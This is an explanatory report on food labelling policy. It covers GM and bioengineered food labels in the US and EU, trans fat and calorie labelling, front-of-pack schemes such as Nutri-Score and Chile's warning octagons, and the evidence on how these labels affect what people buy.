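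The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Commission must first write detailed rules on how developers prove that a plant qualifies. Until the law applies, food from gene-edited plants needs the same label as any other GM food. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports two lawsuits seeking to overturn the law. Slovakia has sued the Parliament and the Council in the Court of Justice, and a German organic breeding association, Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, has brought a case with others in the EU's General Court. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he was worried about the effects on health, according to Týden's *Fico* (2026). Neither lawsuit suspends the law automatically.

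## The fight over genetically modified food labels in the United States, 1992–2026

In May 1992, two years before the first GM food went on sale in the United States, the FDA decided not to require a general label for such food. It based this decision on the phrase "facts material" in the 1938 Act, which it had also used to justify the 1973 nutrition panel. It reasoned that a breeder's method was not a material fact in itself, and that a label was needed only if the method changed the food in a way that mattered to the person eating it. For instance, if a developer put a peanut protein into a tomato, the label would have to warn people with peanut allergies. The FDA knew of no evidence that GM foods as a class differed from other foods in any meaningful way.

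Campaigners challenged the policy in federal court and lost in 2000. The judge accepted the FDA's view that consumer interest alone does not make a production method material. A compulsory GM label therefore had to come from Congress or a state, and the first state to try something similar had already lost in court.

### Vermont's milk label

In November 1993 the FDA approved rBST, a growth hormone that Monsanto made with GM bacteria and sold to dairy farmers to increase milk yield. The FDA found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows and did not require a label. Vermont passed its own labelling law in 1994. Shops could identify milk from treated cows with a blue dot or a blue shelf label, along with a sign explaining the colour and repeating the FDA's finding.

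Dairy trade groups sued. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit voted two to one to block the law. Vermont had argued only that its citizens wanted to know about the hormone, not that it made milk unsafe. The majority held that "consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough state interest" to compel even an accurate statement, because otherwise there would be no end to what states could make firms disclose about their methods. The dissenting judge, Pierre Leval, thought "curiosity" was the wrong word because Vermonters worried about their own health, the health of the cows and the survival of small dairy farms. He considered these concerns good enough reasons to require a truthful label.

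The ruling did not ban process labels, and a legislature that recorded stronger reasons could still try to require them. Meanwhile, the milk market changed without a mandate. Dairies that did not use the hormone said so on their cartons, and in 2008 Walmart and Kroger stopped using milk from treated cows in their own brands.

### Four ballot campaigns

Campaigners for GM labels also went directly to voters. Oregon rejected a labelling measure in 2002 by more than two to one. The next attempt, California's Proposition 37 in November 2012, would have required labels on most packaged food made with GM ingredients. It exempted restaurant meals, alcohol, and meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed.

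Proposition 37 also let consumers sue, so its opponents compared it with Proposition 65 and warned of lawsuits against small grocers. They said the measure would raise a family's food bill by up to $400 a year. That figure assumed that companies would avoid the label by switching to non-GM or organic ingredients, as European companies had done.

In September 2012 a poll for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% of voters in favour of California's ballot measure to label genetically modified food and 25% against. Opponents began advertising on television around the start of October, and by the end of the month the same poll found 44% in favour and 42% against. The measure lost narrowly, and similar measures later failed in three more states. The spending figures below are approximate.

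| Measure | Votes against | Opponents' spending | Supporters' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | 51.4% | $46 million | $9 million |
| Washington, 2013 | 51.1% | $22 million | $8 million |
| Colorado, 2014 | 65.5% | $17 million | $1 million |
| Oregon, 2014 | 50.03% | $21 million | $9 million |

Oregon's measure failed by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. Most of the opponents' money came from seed companies and food manufacturers. Monsanto alone spent about $8 million in California.

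Opinion moved similarly in Washington, where support fell from 66% in September to 46% in October. The timing suggests that the advertising worked, and opponents of labels won by the most in Colorado, where spending was most lopsided. But four elections are too few to show how much the spending affected the results. Support for ballot measures often falls as voters hear the arguments against them, and Colorado's voters were more conservative than those of the other three states. The results do show that surveys overstated support for labels. Campbell, the soup company, later cited a figure of 92% of consumers in favour, yet no state electorate reached 50%.

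In Washington, the largest donor to the campaign against labelling hid where its money came from. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the main trade group for packaged food, collected money from members such as PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and Nestlé and gave $11 million in its own name, because the companies wanted to avoid the criticism they had faced in California. The state's attorney general sued under campaign finance law, which requires campaigns to disclose their donors, and in 2022 the Washington Supreme Court upheld an $18 million penalty.

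### Connecticut, Maine and Vermont

Ballot campaigns for labelling failed, but three New England legislatures passed labelling laws. Connecticut and Maine passed theirs in 2013 and early 2014. Neither wanted to fight the industry in court alone or have companies stop supplying a small market, so each made its law depend on other states passing similar ones. Connecticut's law required four other states to do so, including a neighbour, and the north-eastern states among them had to have more than 20 million people in total. Maine's required a block of five adjoining states that included New Hampshire, the only state bordering Maine. New Hampshire's House rejected a labelling bill in January 2014, and neither law ever took effect.

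Vermont's law, Act 120, had no such condition. Vermont Law School, whose legal clinic helped campaigners draft and defend it, records that the Senate passed it by 28 to 2 and the House by 114 to 30 in April 2014. The governor signed it on 8 May. From 1 July 2016, packaged food in which GM ingredients made up more than 0.9% of the weight would have to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" or a close variant. The law also banned the word "natural" on such food. It exempted restaurant food, meat, dairy products and alcohol. To leave the label off, a manufacturer needed a sworn statement from its suppliers or a certificate from an approved body. Breaking the rule could bring a fine of up to $1,000 a day for each product.

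The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued within weeks, joined by three other trade groups, including the International Dairy Foods Association, which had won the Amestoy case. This time Vermont had prepared by listing its reasons in the preamble to Act 120, including possible effects on biodiversity and native plants, and religious and moral objections to GM food. On 27 April 2015 a federal judge, Christina Reiss, refused to block the law while the case went on. She held that these reasons went beyond curiosity and that the disclosure was factual enough for the lenient Zauderer test. She was more doubtful about the ban on "natural". The industry appealed, and the Second Circuit heard arguments in October 2015 but had not ruled when the law took effect.

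The trade groups had also asked Congress to override Vermont's law. A bill that would have replaced state mandates with a voluntary national label passed the House in July 2015 but failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 16 March 2016. Campbell had already announced in January that it would label all its GM products nationwide. In the days after the Senate vote, General Mills, Kellogg, Mars and ConAgra said they would do the same, because separate packets for Vermont, which had about 0.2% of the country's population, would have cost too much.

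### One month in force

Vermont's Act 120 took effect on 1 July 2016. Some manufacturers sent distributors stickers to add to each packet, and others stopped shipping to the state. Price Chopper, a large supermarket chain there, expected to lose 3,000 to 3,500 products. Shops could keep selling older stock, because until January 2017 the state presumed that any unlabelled packet had reached the shop before the law took effect.

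The Senate passed a new federal labelling law on 7 July, the House passed it on 14 July, and President Obama signed it on 29 July. Vermont stopped enforcing Act 120 on 2 August, according to the state Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule*. The industry then withdrew its appeal, so the Second Circuit never decided whether Amestoy still applied to this kind of label.

The federal law preempted state labelling rules immediately but gave the USDA two years to write a federal rule, which did not become compulsory until January 2022. For five and a half years, no American shopper had a legal right to a GM label. Some companies' voluntary promises to label also lapsed. Store visits by a team of economists suggested that ConAgra and Kellogg were still not labelling their GM products in November 2018. Whole Foods had promised in 2013 that every GM product in its stores would carry a label by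 2018, but it suspended the deadline that year while its suppliers waited for the federal rule.

### What the Vermont label did to sales

Before 2016, most evidence about how Americans would react to a compulsory GM label came from surveys and laboratory experiments. Vermont then provided a short, messy natural experiment. *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) used weekly checkout records to compare about 55 Vermont stores with about 150 in Washington and Oregon, where voters had narrowly rejected the same label.

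Nobody knew exactly which packets in Vermont had labels that July, so the economists studied Campbell's soup, which probably had them. They also followed foods labelled organic or non-GMO, which shoppers could buy instead to avoid GM ingredients. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in sales in the comparison states from the change in Vermont. It assumes that sales in both places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

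The team measured sales in logarithms, so a difference of 0.01 means roughly 1%. Between the five weeks before the deadline and the four weeks after it, average sales of each soup fell by 0.04 in Vermont and rose by 0.02 in the other two states. Vermont's sales therefore fell by 0.06, or about 6%, relative to the other states. The full model also adjusted for price, which matters because soup became about 5% more expensive in Vermont than in the other states over the same period.

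The published version of *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (Fan, Stevens and Thomas, 2022) found that soup sales fell by 5.9%, while sales of non-GMO products rose by 2.5% and organic products by 1.7%. Seed World's *Mandatory Labeling Could Impact Sales of GE Products* (2022) reported the 5.9% as a fall in sales of GM foods generally, but the figure covered only one company's soup. All three changes reversed after the law ended, with soup sales rising by 6% in the following months. The increases in organic and non-GMO sales were larger in areas with less education.

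The soup result may have little to do with the label. Campbell had promised to label its products across the country, and the economists began their baseline in late May because labelled cans had probably reached the shelves by then. If so, the cans in Vermont did not change on 1 July and were the same as those in Oregon. The difference would then come from the publicity around the law, which was much heavier in Vermont. The economists acknowledged that their estimate includes the effect of greater awareness, and they had no data on which cans in the comparison states had labels.

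Researchers from Cornell, the University of Massachusetts and Imperial College London found no loss of sales for GM foods in retail purchase data from Vermont, according to Food Processing's *Research Confirms GMO Labeling Had No Effect on Sales* (2023). A master's thesis that compared breakfast foods in Vermont and Oregon also found no significant effect on sales. In *Awareness, not mandatory GMO labels, shifts consumer preference*, Fleischman (2022) attributes the change in shoppers' preferences to publicity around the legislation, combined with the voluntary non-GMO labels already on many products. The campaigns for mandatory labels therefore seem to have increased sales of food voluntarily labelled non-GMO.

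Food manufacturers responded more clearly than shoppers did. Beet sugar and cane sugar are chemically the same, but nearly all American sugar beets are GM and the cane was not. The economists Carter and Schaefer, cited by Thomas and colleagues, found that manufacturers responded to Vermont's law by replacing beet sugar with cane sugar. Beet sugar then sold at a 13% discount, while cane sugar sold at a 1% premium. Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid a label, as they had in Europe, although shoppers had shown little sign of minding it. Beet growers bore most of the cost and later joined the lawsuit over the federal rule.

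### What it did to attitudes

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, asked whether the label frightened people. They combined Kolodinsky's surveys of Vermonters' views on GM food, taken before and after the law took effect, with Lusk's monthly national surveys. The data covered more than 7,800 people between 2014 and 2017. After adjusting for age, income and similar differences, they found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the rest of the country, where it was still rising.

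Lusk himself had worried that shoppers would read a compulsory label as a warning. *Labeling decreases opposition toward GMOs, study finds* (Alliance for Science, 2018) reports that he concluded the concern was "likely misplaced". Labels may have reduced opposition because people feel less threatened by something they can choose to avoid, or because disclosure makes them trust companies more. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

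The 19% figure is fragile, partly because the two surveys asked different questions. Vermonters rated their support for or opposition to GM food, while the national sample rated how concerned they were about it, according to Purdue University's *Ag economists*. Both surveys used a five-point scale, and comparing changes over time reduces the problem, but not if concern and opposition change at different rates. Vermont had also just spent two years arguing about GM food, so opposition might have eased after the campaign ended even without labels.

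In a separate Vermont survey by Kolodinsky, Morris and Pazuniak, about a third of respondents remembered seeing a GM label. Slightly more than half of those had used it to act on views they already held. Only about 4% of all respondents said the label had changed what they wanted or bought.

The sales and attitude studies can both be right, since a label might slightly reduce soup sales for a few weeks and still reassure people over a longer period. Neither found anything like the collapse the industry had predicted. But the Vermont evidence is weak support for any claim about a permanent national label, because shoppers saw an unknown number of labels for one month, in a state with an unusually strong organic movement.

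### The federal standard

The 2016 federal law is called the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard. The USDA received more than 112,000 responses to a preliminary list of thirty questions, according to its *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), and published its final rule in December 2018.

Manufacturers check their ingredients against the USDA's list of GM foods, which had thirteen entries in 2018, including maize, soya, canola, sugar beet and a type of salmon. If a product has an ingredient on the list, the company must disclose it or keep records showing why it need not. It can disclose with a sentence on the packet, a USDA symbol, or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The rule added a fourth option, a number that shoppers could text. As in Europe, meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed need no disclosure. Restaurants and very small manufacturers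 are exempt.

Congress defined a bioengineered food as one that "contains" genetic material modified in a laboratory in a way that could not occur through conventional breeding or in nature. That last condition excludes many gene-edited plants. The EU adopted a similar exemption ten years later.

Labelling campaigners objected to several choices that Congress and the USDA had made, including the term "bioengineered". American shoppers knew "GMO" and "genetically engineered", and Congress had allowed the USDA to pick a similar term. The USDA required "bioengineered" on every disclosure, arguing that Congress had used the word and that a single term would avoid confusion. Companies may add the familiar terms but cannot use them instead.

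The digital code drew the most criticism, because shoppers must use a phone to follow a link for each product. Congress had ordered the USDA to study whether shoppers could get the information this way and, if they could not, to add a "comparable" option. The study found that they could not under ordinary shopping conditions. The USDA kept the code anyway, saying that Congress had left it no authority to drop it, and added the text-message option, which also requires a phone.

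Vermont's 0.9% threshold and the federal 5% threshold measure different things, though a researcher on the soup study, quoted by Penn State, contrasted the two. Vermont's was a share of the whole product's weight and covered ingredients the company had added on purpose. The federal threshold covers only accidental traces within each ingredient. It looks much looser than Vermont's, but a soup deliberately made with GM soya flour at 0.5% of its weight needs a federal disclosure and would not have needed Vermont's label. For accidental mixing, the federal limit is more than five times the EU's 0.9%.

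The exemption for refined foods mattered far more than the threshold. The USDA decided that a food does not "contain" modified genetic material if tests cannot detect any, or if the company uses a refining process shown to remove it. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1998 but replaced it in 2003 with a system that traces ingredients on paper. Most GM maize, soya and sugar beet that Americans eat directly reaches them as oil, syrup or sugar. *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* (Inklebarger, 2026) gives an estimate that the rule exempted 70% to 80% of GM foods. Maize chips needed a disclosure, but potato crisps fried in GM maize oil and most soft drinks did not.

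The penalties are weak as well. Knowingly failing to disclose is illegal, and the USDA can audit a company's records. But the law sets no fine and bars the USDA from recalling a product over a missing disclosure. The agency's main sanction is to publish the results of an investigation. States may not adopt a stricter standard, but they may adopt an identical one and attach their own remedies to it.

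Companies could begin complying in 2020 and had to comply from 1 January 2022. Alliance for Science's *Study suggests new US GMO labeling law likely to have little effect* (2022) gives an estimated cost to the food industry of $569 million to $3.6 billion in the first year and $68 million to $391 million a year after that. The first year costs more because companies have to check ingredients and change packets only once.

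### Natural Grocers v. Rollins

In July 2020 organic retailers and campaign groups, including the Center for Food Safety, sued the USDA over the word "bioengineered", the digital disclosure options and the exemption for refined foods. One of the retailers, Natural Grocers, runs 162 stores that try to stock no GM food. It told the court that it had to pay to find out which refined products came from GM crops, and that a full disclosure rule would make this unnecessary. It wanted the label mainly to help it decide what to stock, much as European supermarkets had used ingredient information in 1999. Two sugar beet associations and the American Farm Bureau Federation joined the case on the government's side.

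In September 2022 a federal judge in California, James Donato, ruled that both digital options were unlawful but left them in place while the USDA rewrote them. He rejected the other two claims. The retailers appealed, and on 31 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit unanimously granted most of what they had asked for, in *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins*.

On refined foods, the court started from the ordinary meaning of "contain", which is to have something inside. A bottle of oil can therefore contain modified DNA even if a particular test can't find it. The USDA acknowledged in its own rule that an insensitive test could miss DNA that was present. The rule also let a company rely on a refining process that it had validated once, even if better tests later found DNA in the oil.

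The decision was narrow, because the court rejected the retailers' further argument that the USDA must require disclosure for every refined food made from GM crops. A separate clause of the law tells the USDA to decide how much of a bioengineered substance makes a food bioengineered. The agency could use that power to set a minimum amount, and the law firm Covington noted that a limit based on detection might qualify. The court had struck down the exemption because the USDA had defended it as the plain meaning of the law, and a court cannot uphold an agency's rule for a reason the agency did not give.

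The court upheld the word "bioengineered" but ordered Judge Donato to cancel the two digital options from a future date, since the USDA could not lawfully readopt them in their existing form.

The two sides then argued about timing. *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that both agreed to end the refined-food exemption on 1 January 2028. The government asked for another year on the digital options, so that companies would know which products needed a disclosure before they redesigned their packaging. It also told the court that its mistake about refined foods was close to a "technical" one and that it could adopt the same rule again.

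On 3 August 2026 Judge Donato set a single deadline of 1 January 2028, and the 2018 rule applies in full until then. The USDA said it would propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026, finish it by the end of the year, and follow it with a rule on digital disclosure in 2027. The definition was still only a plan in late August, according to Wiley Rein's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline*. If no replacement is in force by the deadline, companies will have to follow what remains of the 2018 rule.

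News reports treated the order as the end of the exemption. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, wrote that crisps and soft drinks made with highly refined maize oil or sugar could no longer be exempt. Inklebarger's headline predicted labels on about 80% of American food products, but the article's estimate referred to the share of GM foods that had escaped the rule. Both outcomes depend on the USDA, which has said it has the power to restore the exemption on different legal grounds. A new exemption would probably lead to another lawsuit. Even if the USDA does not restore the exemption, cooking oil made from GM soya will not need a federal disclosure until 2028, eleven and a half years after Vermont briefly required a label on it.

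## Trans fat, calorie counts and front-of-pack warnings, 1993–2026

The nutrition panel that became compulsory in 1994 listed total fat and saturated fat but not trans fat. Food companies made most trans fat by bubbling hydrogen through vegetable oil, which makes the oil partly solid and slower to go rancid. These partially hydrogenated oils were cheap, and companies used them in margarine, biscuits, crackers and frying fat. A packet of crackers could list very little saturated fat and still contain several grams of a fat at least as bad for the heart.

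### Trans fat, from petition to label

The FDA explained in *Trans Fatty Acids in Nutrition Labeling* (2003) that it had left trans fat off the 1993 panel because scientists did not yet agree on its effects. In February 1994 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asked the FDA to count trans fat as saturated fat on the label. The agency took almost six years to propose a rule, which would have combined the two fats in one figure, with the amount of trans fat in a footnote. In September 2001 the White House budget office urged the agency to give the rule higher priority because evidence linking trans fat to heart disease was growing.

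The final rule of July 2003 gave trans fat its own line, in grams per serving. The line had no percent Daily Value, because the Institute of Medicine had advised people to eat as little trans fat as possible and set no recommended amount. The FDA had also proposed a footnote repeating that advice, but withdrew it to gather more consumer research. The label therefore gave shoppers a number but no guidance on whether it was high. The line became compulsory on 1 January 2006, almost twelve years after the petition.

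Some companies changed their recipes well before that date. Frito-Lay removed trans fat from Doritos, Tostitos and Cheetos in 2003, and other large brands followed. The FDA later estimated that the average American's intake of trans fat from partially hydrogenated oils fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to 1 gram in 2012, a drop of 78%. Estimates of diet are rough, but researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also found that trans fat levels in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009.

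Critics had feared that companies would replace trans fat with saturated fat. In a 2010 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Mozaffarian, Jacobson and Greenstein examined 83 reformulated brand-name foods. The combined amount of trans and saturated fat had fallen in about nine out of ten.

A loophole let companies print zero on the label for any amount of trans fat below 0.5 grams a serving. Someone who ate five servings of a biscuit with 0.4 grams in each would get 2 grams of trans fat from a packet that declared none. That is close to the limit some health bodies recommend, 1% of calories, or about 2.2 grams on a 2,000-calorie diet.

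Companies also faced pressures other than the label. A lawyer sued Kraft over the trans fat in Oreos in 2003, and New York City began restricting trans fat in restaurants in 2007. But the lawyer soon dropped the suit, and the restaurant rules came later and did not cover packaged food, so the label better explains the early changes to packaged food. Trans fat was also unusually easy to replace. Companies could remove it without most customers tasting the difference, and could then advertise "0 grams trans fat" on the front of the packet.

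In May 2004, with the label rule written but not yet in force, CSPI petitioned the FDA to act against partially hydrogenated oils themselves. Companies had used these oils without individual approval because the oils counted as "generally recognized as safe". The FDA did not act on the petition for nine years. Fred Kummerow, a biochemist who had studied trans fat since the 1950s, filed his own petition in 2009 and sued the agency in 2013. That November the FDA announced its preliminary view that the oils no longer qualified as safe. It made the decision final in June 2015 and gave companies three years to comply.

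This sequence gives some support to Frohlich's argument that a label can delay a stronger rule, since Denmark limited artificial trans fat by law in 2004. But the label also made the American ban easier, because by 2015 most companies had already paid to reformulate and fewer had a reason to oppose it.

### Calories on the menu

The 1990 Act exempted restaurants from compulsory nutrition labels. New York City adopted its own calorie-labelling rule in December 2006, but it applied only to restaurants that already published calorie counts voluntarily. A federal judge struck it down because the Act preempted local rules on voluntary nutrition claims. The city rewrote the rule to cover every chain with at least fifteen outlets, and menu boards began to show calories in spring 2008. The Second Circuit upheld the new version in 2009 under the lenient Zauderer test.

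Restaurants had fought New York's rule, but other cities and states soon passed their own versions, and the industry's main trade association came to support a single federal mandate. Congress included one in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010. It covers chains with twenty or more outlets and preempts state and local rules that differ from it. The FDA did not finish its regulations until December 2014. Pizza chains objected that most of their customers ordered by phone or online, and supermarkets argued that they were not restaurants. The agency and Congress postponed the deadline three times, and chains had to comply on 7 May 2018, more than eight years after the law passed.

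The best-known study of menu calories is *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (2011), by Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen. It compared Starbucks' 222 New York shops with 94 in Boston and Philadelphia, where menus did not change, using records of more than 100 million purchases from before and after New York's calorie-posting rule took effect. Calories per purchase fell by 6% in New York, from 247 to 232. Almost all of the fall came from food rather than drinks, mainly because customers bought fewer food items. Starbucks lost no revenue on average, and shops close to a Dunkin' Donuts gained some.

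This is a strong natural experiment, with a clear start date, a comparison group and records of real purchases. But it covers one company, whose customers were probably richer and better educated than most people who eat at chain restaurants. Elbel and colleagues (2009) collected receipts from fast-food customers in poor parts of New York and found no change in calories bought, though about 28% of the customers who noticed the calorie counts said the information had influenced them.

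Later studies suggest that the effect is small and may fade. Petimar and colleagues (2019) followed 104 fast-food restaurants in the southern United States that began posting calories in 2017. Customers at first bought about 60 fewer calories per purchase, or 4%, but the reduction gradually shrank to about 23 calories after a year.

The Cochrane collaboration, which reviews medical and public health evidence, published its latest review of calorie labels in January 2025. It covered 25 studies, 16 of them in real settings such as restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. On average, labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Cochrane's previous review, in 2018, had estimated a reduction of about 47 calories, but from weaker evidence: only three randomised trials in restaurants.

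Restaurants may have responded more than their customers. Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021) examined the menus of 59 large American chains from 2012 to 2019. Dishes that stayed on the menu kept the same calories, but dishes introduced after the national deadline averaged 113 fewer calories (about 25%) than those introduced before it. The law covered every large chain at once, so the study had no comparison group, and a fashion for lighter food could explain part of the difference.

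### Traffic lights and Nutri-Score in Europe

European governments meanwhile tried to put simpler labels on the front of packets. In 2006 Britain's Food Standards Agency recommended a traffic-light label, which marks fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt as red, amber or green. Several supermarkets adopted it, but large manufacturers and the biggest supermarket chain, Tesco, preferred Guideline Daily Amounts, which gave each nutrient as a percentage of a day's allowance.

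A breakfast cereal with 37 grams of sugar per 100 grams gets a red light under the current traffic-light rules, because it has more than 22.5 grams. The industry's percentage label would show that a 30-gram serving provides 12% of an adult's daily sugar allowance, which sounds modest. Two years after both labels appeared in Britain, the percentage label was on 62% of products and traffic lights were on 30%, according to a review of 39 studies by Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023), *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*.

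The European Parliament rejected compulsory traffic-light labels in June 2010, after heavy lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbyists, reported that the food industry had spent €1 billion to stop them, a figure that is hard to verify. The EU law adopted the next year required a nutrition table, which usually appears on the back of the packet. National governments could recommend a front-of-pack label but not require one. Britain introduced a revised, voluntary traffic-light label in 2013, and about three-quarters of its packaged food now carries it.

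France adopted Nutri-Score in 2017, also as a voluntary label. It combines a food's good and bad nutrients into a single grade, from a dark green A to a dark orange E. That year six multinationals, including Coca-Cola, Nestlé and Unilever, promoted a rival traffic-light label that set its red lights by portion size, so that foods eaten in small portions would get fewer of them. Health groups attacked the label, and the companies dropped it in 2018. Nestlé then adopted Nutri-Score.

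The European Commission promised in 2020 to propose a compulsory label for the whole EU by the end of 2022. Italy led the opposition, arguing that Nutri-Score gave unfairly poor grades to Italian cheeses and cured hams, and the Commission missed its deadline. Nutri-Score was voluntary, so companies could leave it. Danone, an early supporter, said in 2024 that it would take Nutri-Score off its yogurt drinks after a stricter formula lowered their grades.

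Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that manufacturers mostly put voluntary labels on their healthier products. In the studies they reviewed, no voluntary label with colours, stars or grades appeared on more than about a third of products. Labels that gave only numbers had no effect on recipes, though only two studies tested this.

### Chile's black octagons

Chile passed a mandatory warning-label law in 2012 and began enforcing it in June 2016. Packaged food with added sugar, salt or saturated fat must carry a black "high in" octagon for each limit it exceeds on calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019, which brought the sugar limit for solid food down from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 10. The law also restricts advertising to children for foods that carry an octagon and bans their sale in schools.

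Taillie and colleagues (2020) followed the shopping of about 2,400 Chilean households and found that purchases of sugary drinks fell by 24% in the first eighteen months. They measured the fall against earlier trends because they had no comparison country. Across all packaged food and drink, calories from products with octagons fell by about 24%, but households bought more of other products, so total calories fell by only about 3.5%.

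A later estimate, covering the stricter second stage, put the fall in calories bought at 8.3% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 11.6%). Evans, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2025) cite this estimate in *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies* and note that the limits on advertising may explain part of the fall.

The octagons also changed what companies sold. Within about a year of the law taking effect, the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44%. The studies reviewed by Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that sugar fell by an average of more than 30% in sugary drinks and 15% in breakfast cereals, but saturated fat changed little. Companies often replaced the sugar with sweeteners. Calories are harder to remove. The average reduction was 3.9%, but the interval runs from a 12.5% fall to a 5% rise, so there may have been no reduction at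 all.

Companies mostly reformulated products that were just over a limit, and they typically cut just enough to get under it. Under the first sugar limit, a cereal with 24 grams of sugar per 100 grams could lose its octagon with a small change to the recipe, whereas a cereal with 40 grams had to lose almost half its sugar. A fixed threshold gives a company no reason to improve a very sugary product a little, or to go any further once the octagon is gone. Few companies changed their recipes before the deadline, although they had known about the law for four years.

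Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied how shoppers and companies responded to the labels in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, mainly using data on breakfast cereal. Shoppers moved away from cereals with octagons, especially those they had wrongly thought healthy. They learned little from an octagon on a cereal they already knew was sugary. The paper estimated that the labels left consumers better off and that companies' recipe changes increased the benefit.

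### Adding sesame to avoid cleaning it up

An American allergy law produced the opposite kind of recipe change. The FASTER Act of 2021 required food companies to declare sesame as the ninth major allergen from 1 January 2023. More than a million Americans are allergic to sesame, and until then companies could list it under general terms such as "spices" or "natural flavours".

Sesame seeds spread easily in a bakery, so a company that made both sesame and plain buns had to clean thoroughly or use separate production lines to keep sesame out of the plain ones. It could not print "contains sesame" on plain buns as a precaution, because the FDA considers it misbranding to declare an ingredient that is not in the food. But if it added a little sesame flour to the plain buns, the declaration became true and the company no longer had to keep sesame out.

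Several large bakeries added sesame to their products. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that Olive Garden, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A were among the restaurant chains whose food now contained added sesame. People with sesame allergies lost products they had eaten safely for years. The FDA said it did not support the practice but that it was legal. In 2024 the agency sent a warning letter to Bimbo, one of the country's largest bakers, for listing allergens that its products did not contain.

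The incentive resembles the one behind over-warning under Proposition 65, but here the FDA did penalise false declarations, so bakers changed the food to match the label.

### What the pooled studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest summary of food labelling. It combined 60 studies from 11 countries, covering packets, menus and supermarket shelf signs, and analysed consumers and producers separately.

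| | Change with labels | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumers' intake** | | | |
| Calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| **Content of products** | | | |
| Trans fat | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |
| Sodium | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |

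Trans fat has by far the largest effect in the table, but the estimate comes from three studies, and the true effect could be anywhere from about a third to nine-tenths. Labels had no significant effect on the sugar, saturated fat or calories in products, or on how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, noted in Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) that trans fat and sodium are additives, which companies may find easier to change than what is naturally in the food. Chile's experience with sugar in drinks fits this idea, because that sugar is also an additive.

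Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between voluntary and compulsory labels, whereas Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that compulsory labels had larger and more reliable effects on recipes. The more recent review is the better guide because Shangguan's team searched for studies in 2014, two years before Chile's law took effect, and had very few studies of producers to compare.

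Most of the consumer studies measured a single meal or shopping trip. Someone who orders a smaller lunch because of a calorie count may eat more at dinner, so a 6.6% fall in calories at the point of choice is probably an upper limit on the change in a person's diet.

The main source on front-of-pack labels is *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song, Brown and colleagues, 2021). It uses network meta-analysis, which compares labels that researchers have rarely tested against each other. If some experiments compare octagonal warnings with no label and others compare traffic lights with no label, the method can use the shared no-label comparison to estimate how octagonal warnings would do against traffic lights.

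Research found that Chilean-style warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61, and traffic-light labels by 1.5. If 20 out of 100 shoppers would pick the healthier product with no label, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The warning would raise the odds to about 0.9, which is 47 shoppers in 100. Traffic-light labels would raise the number of shoppers to 27.

The 3.61 needs caution because such a large effect for warnings is hard to reconcile with two other findings in the same review. In a direct comparison, Nutri-Score was about 1.5 times as good as warnings at steering people towards healthier products, yet it is not among the labels the review lists as improving such choices compared with no label. The review also reported that results for some outcomes were inconsistent across the network. Its overall conclusion was more modest, that colour-coded labels are better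 at encouraging healthy choices and warnings are better at discouraging unhealthy ones.

About 95% of the 156 studies took place in laboratories or online, and more than two-thirds had a high risk of bias. In a typical experiment, people see a few products on a screen with the label in plain view, often spend no money, and know that someone is watching their choices. In a shop, the same people pass thousands of products, buy many items out of habit, look at a packet for a few seconds at most, and care about the price. The Grenoble auctions of GM food had shown that ordinary labels are easy to miss.

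Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2021) tested four front-of-pack labels in 60 French supermarkets, putting 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products and analysing about 1.7 million purchases. The effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score, the most effective of the four, raised sales of the healthiest third of products by 14% but did not reduce sales of the least healthy. It improved the nutritional quality of the labelled food that people bought by only 2.5%.

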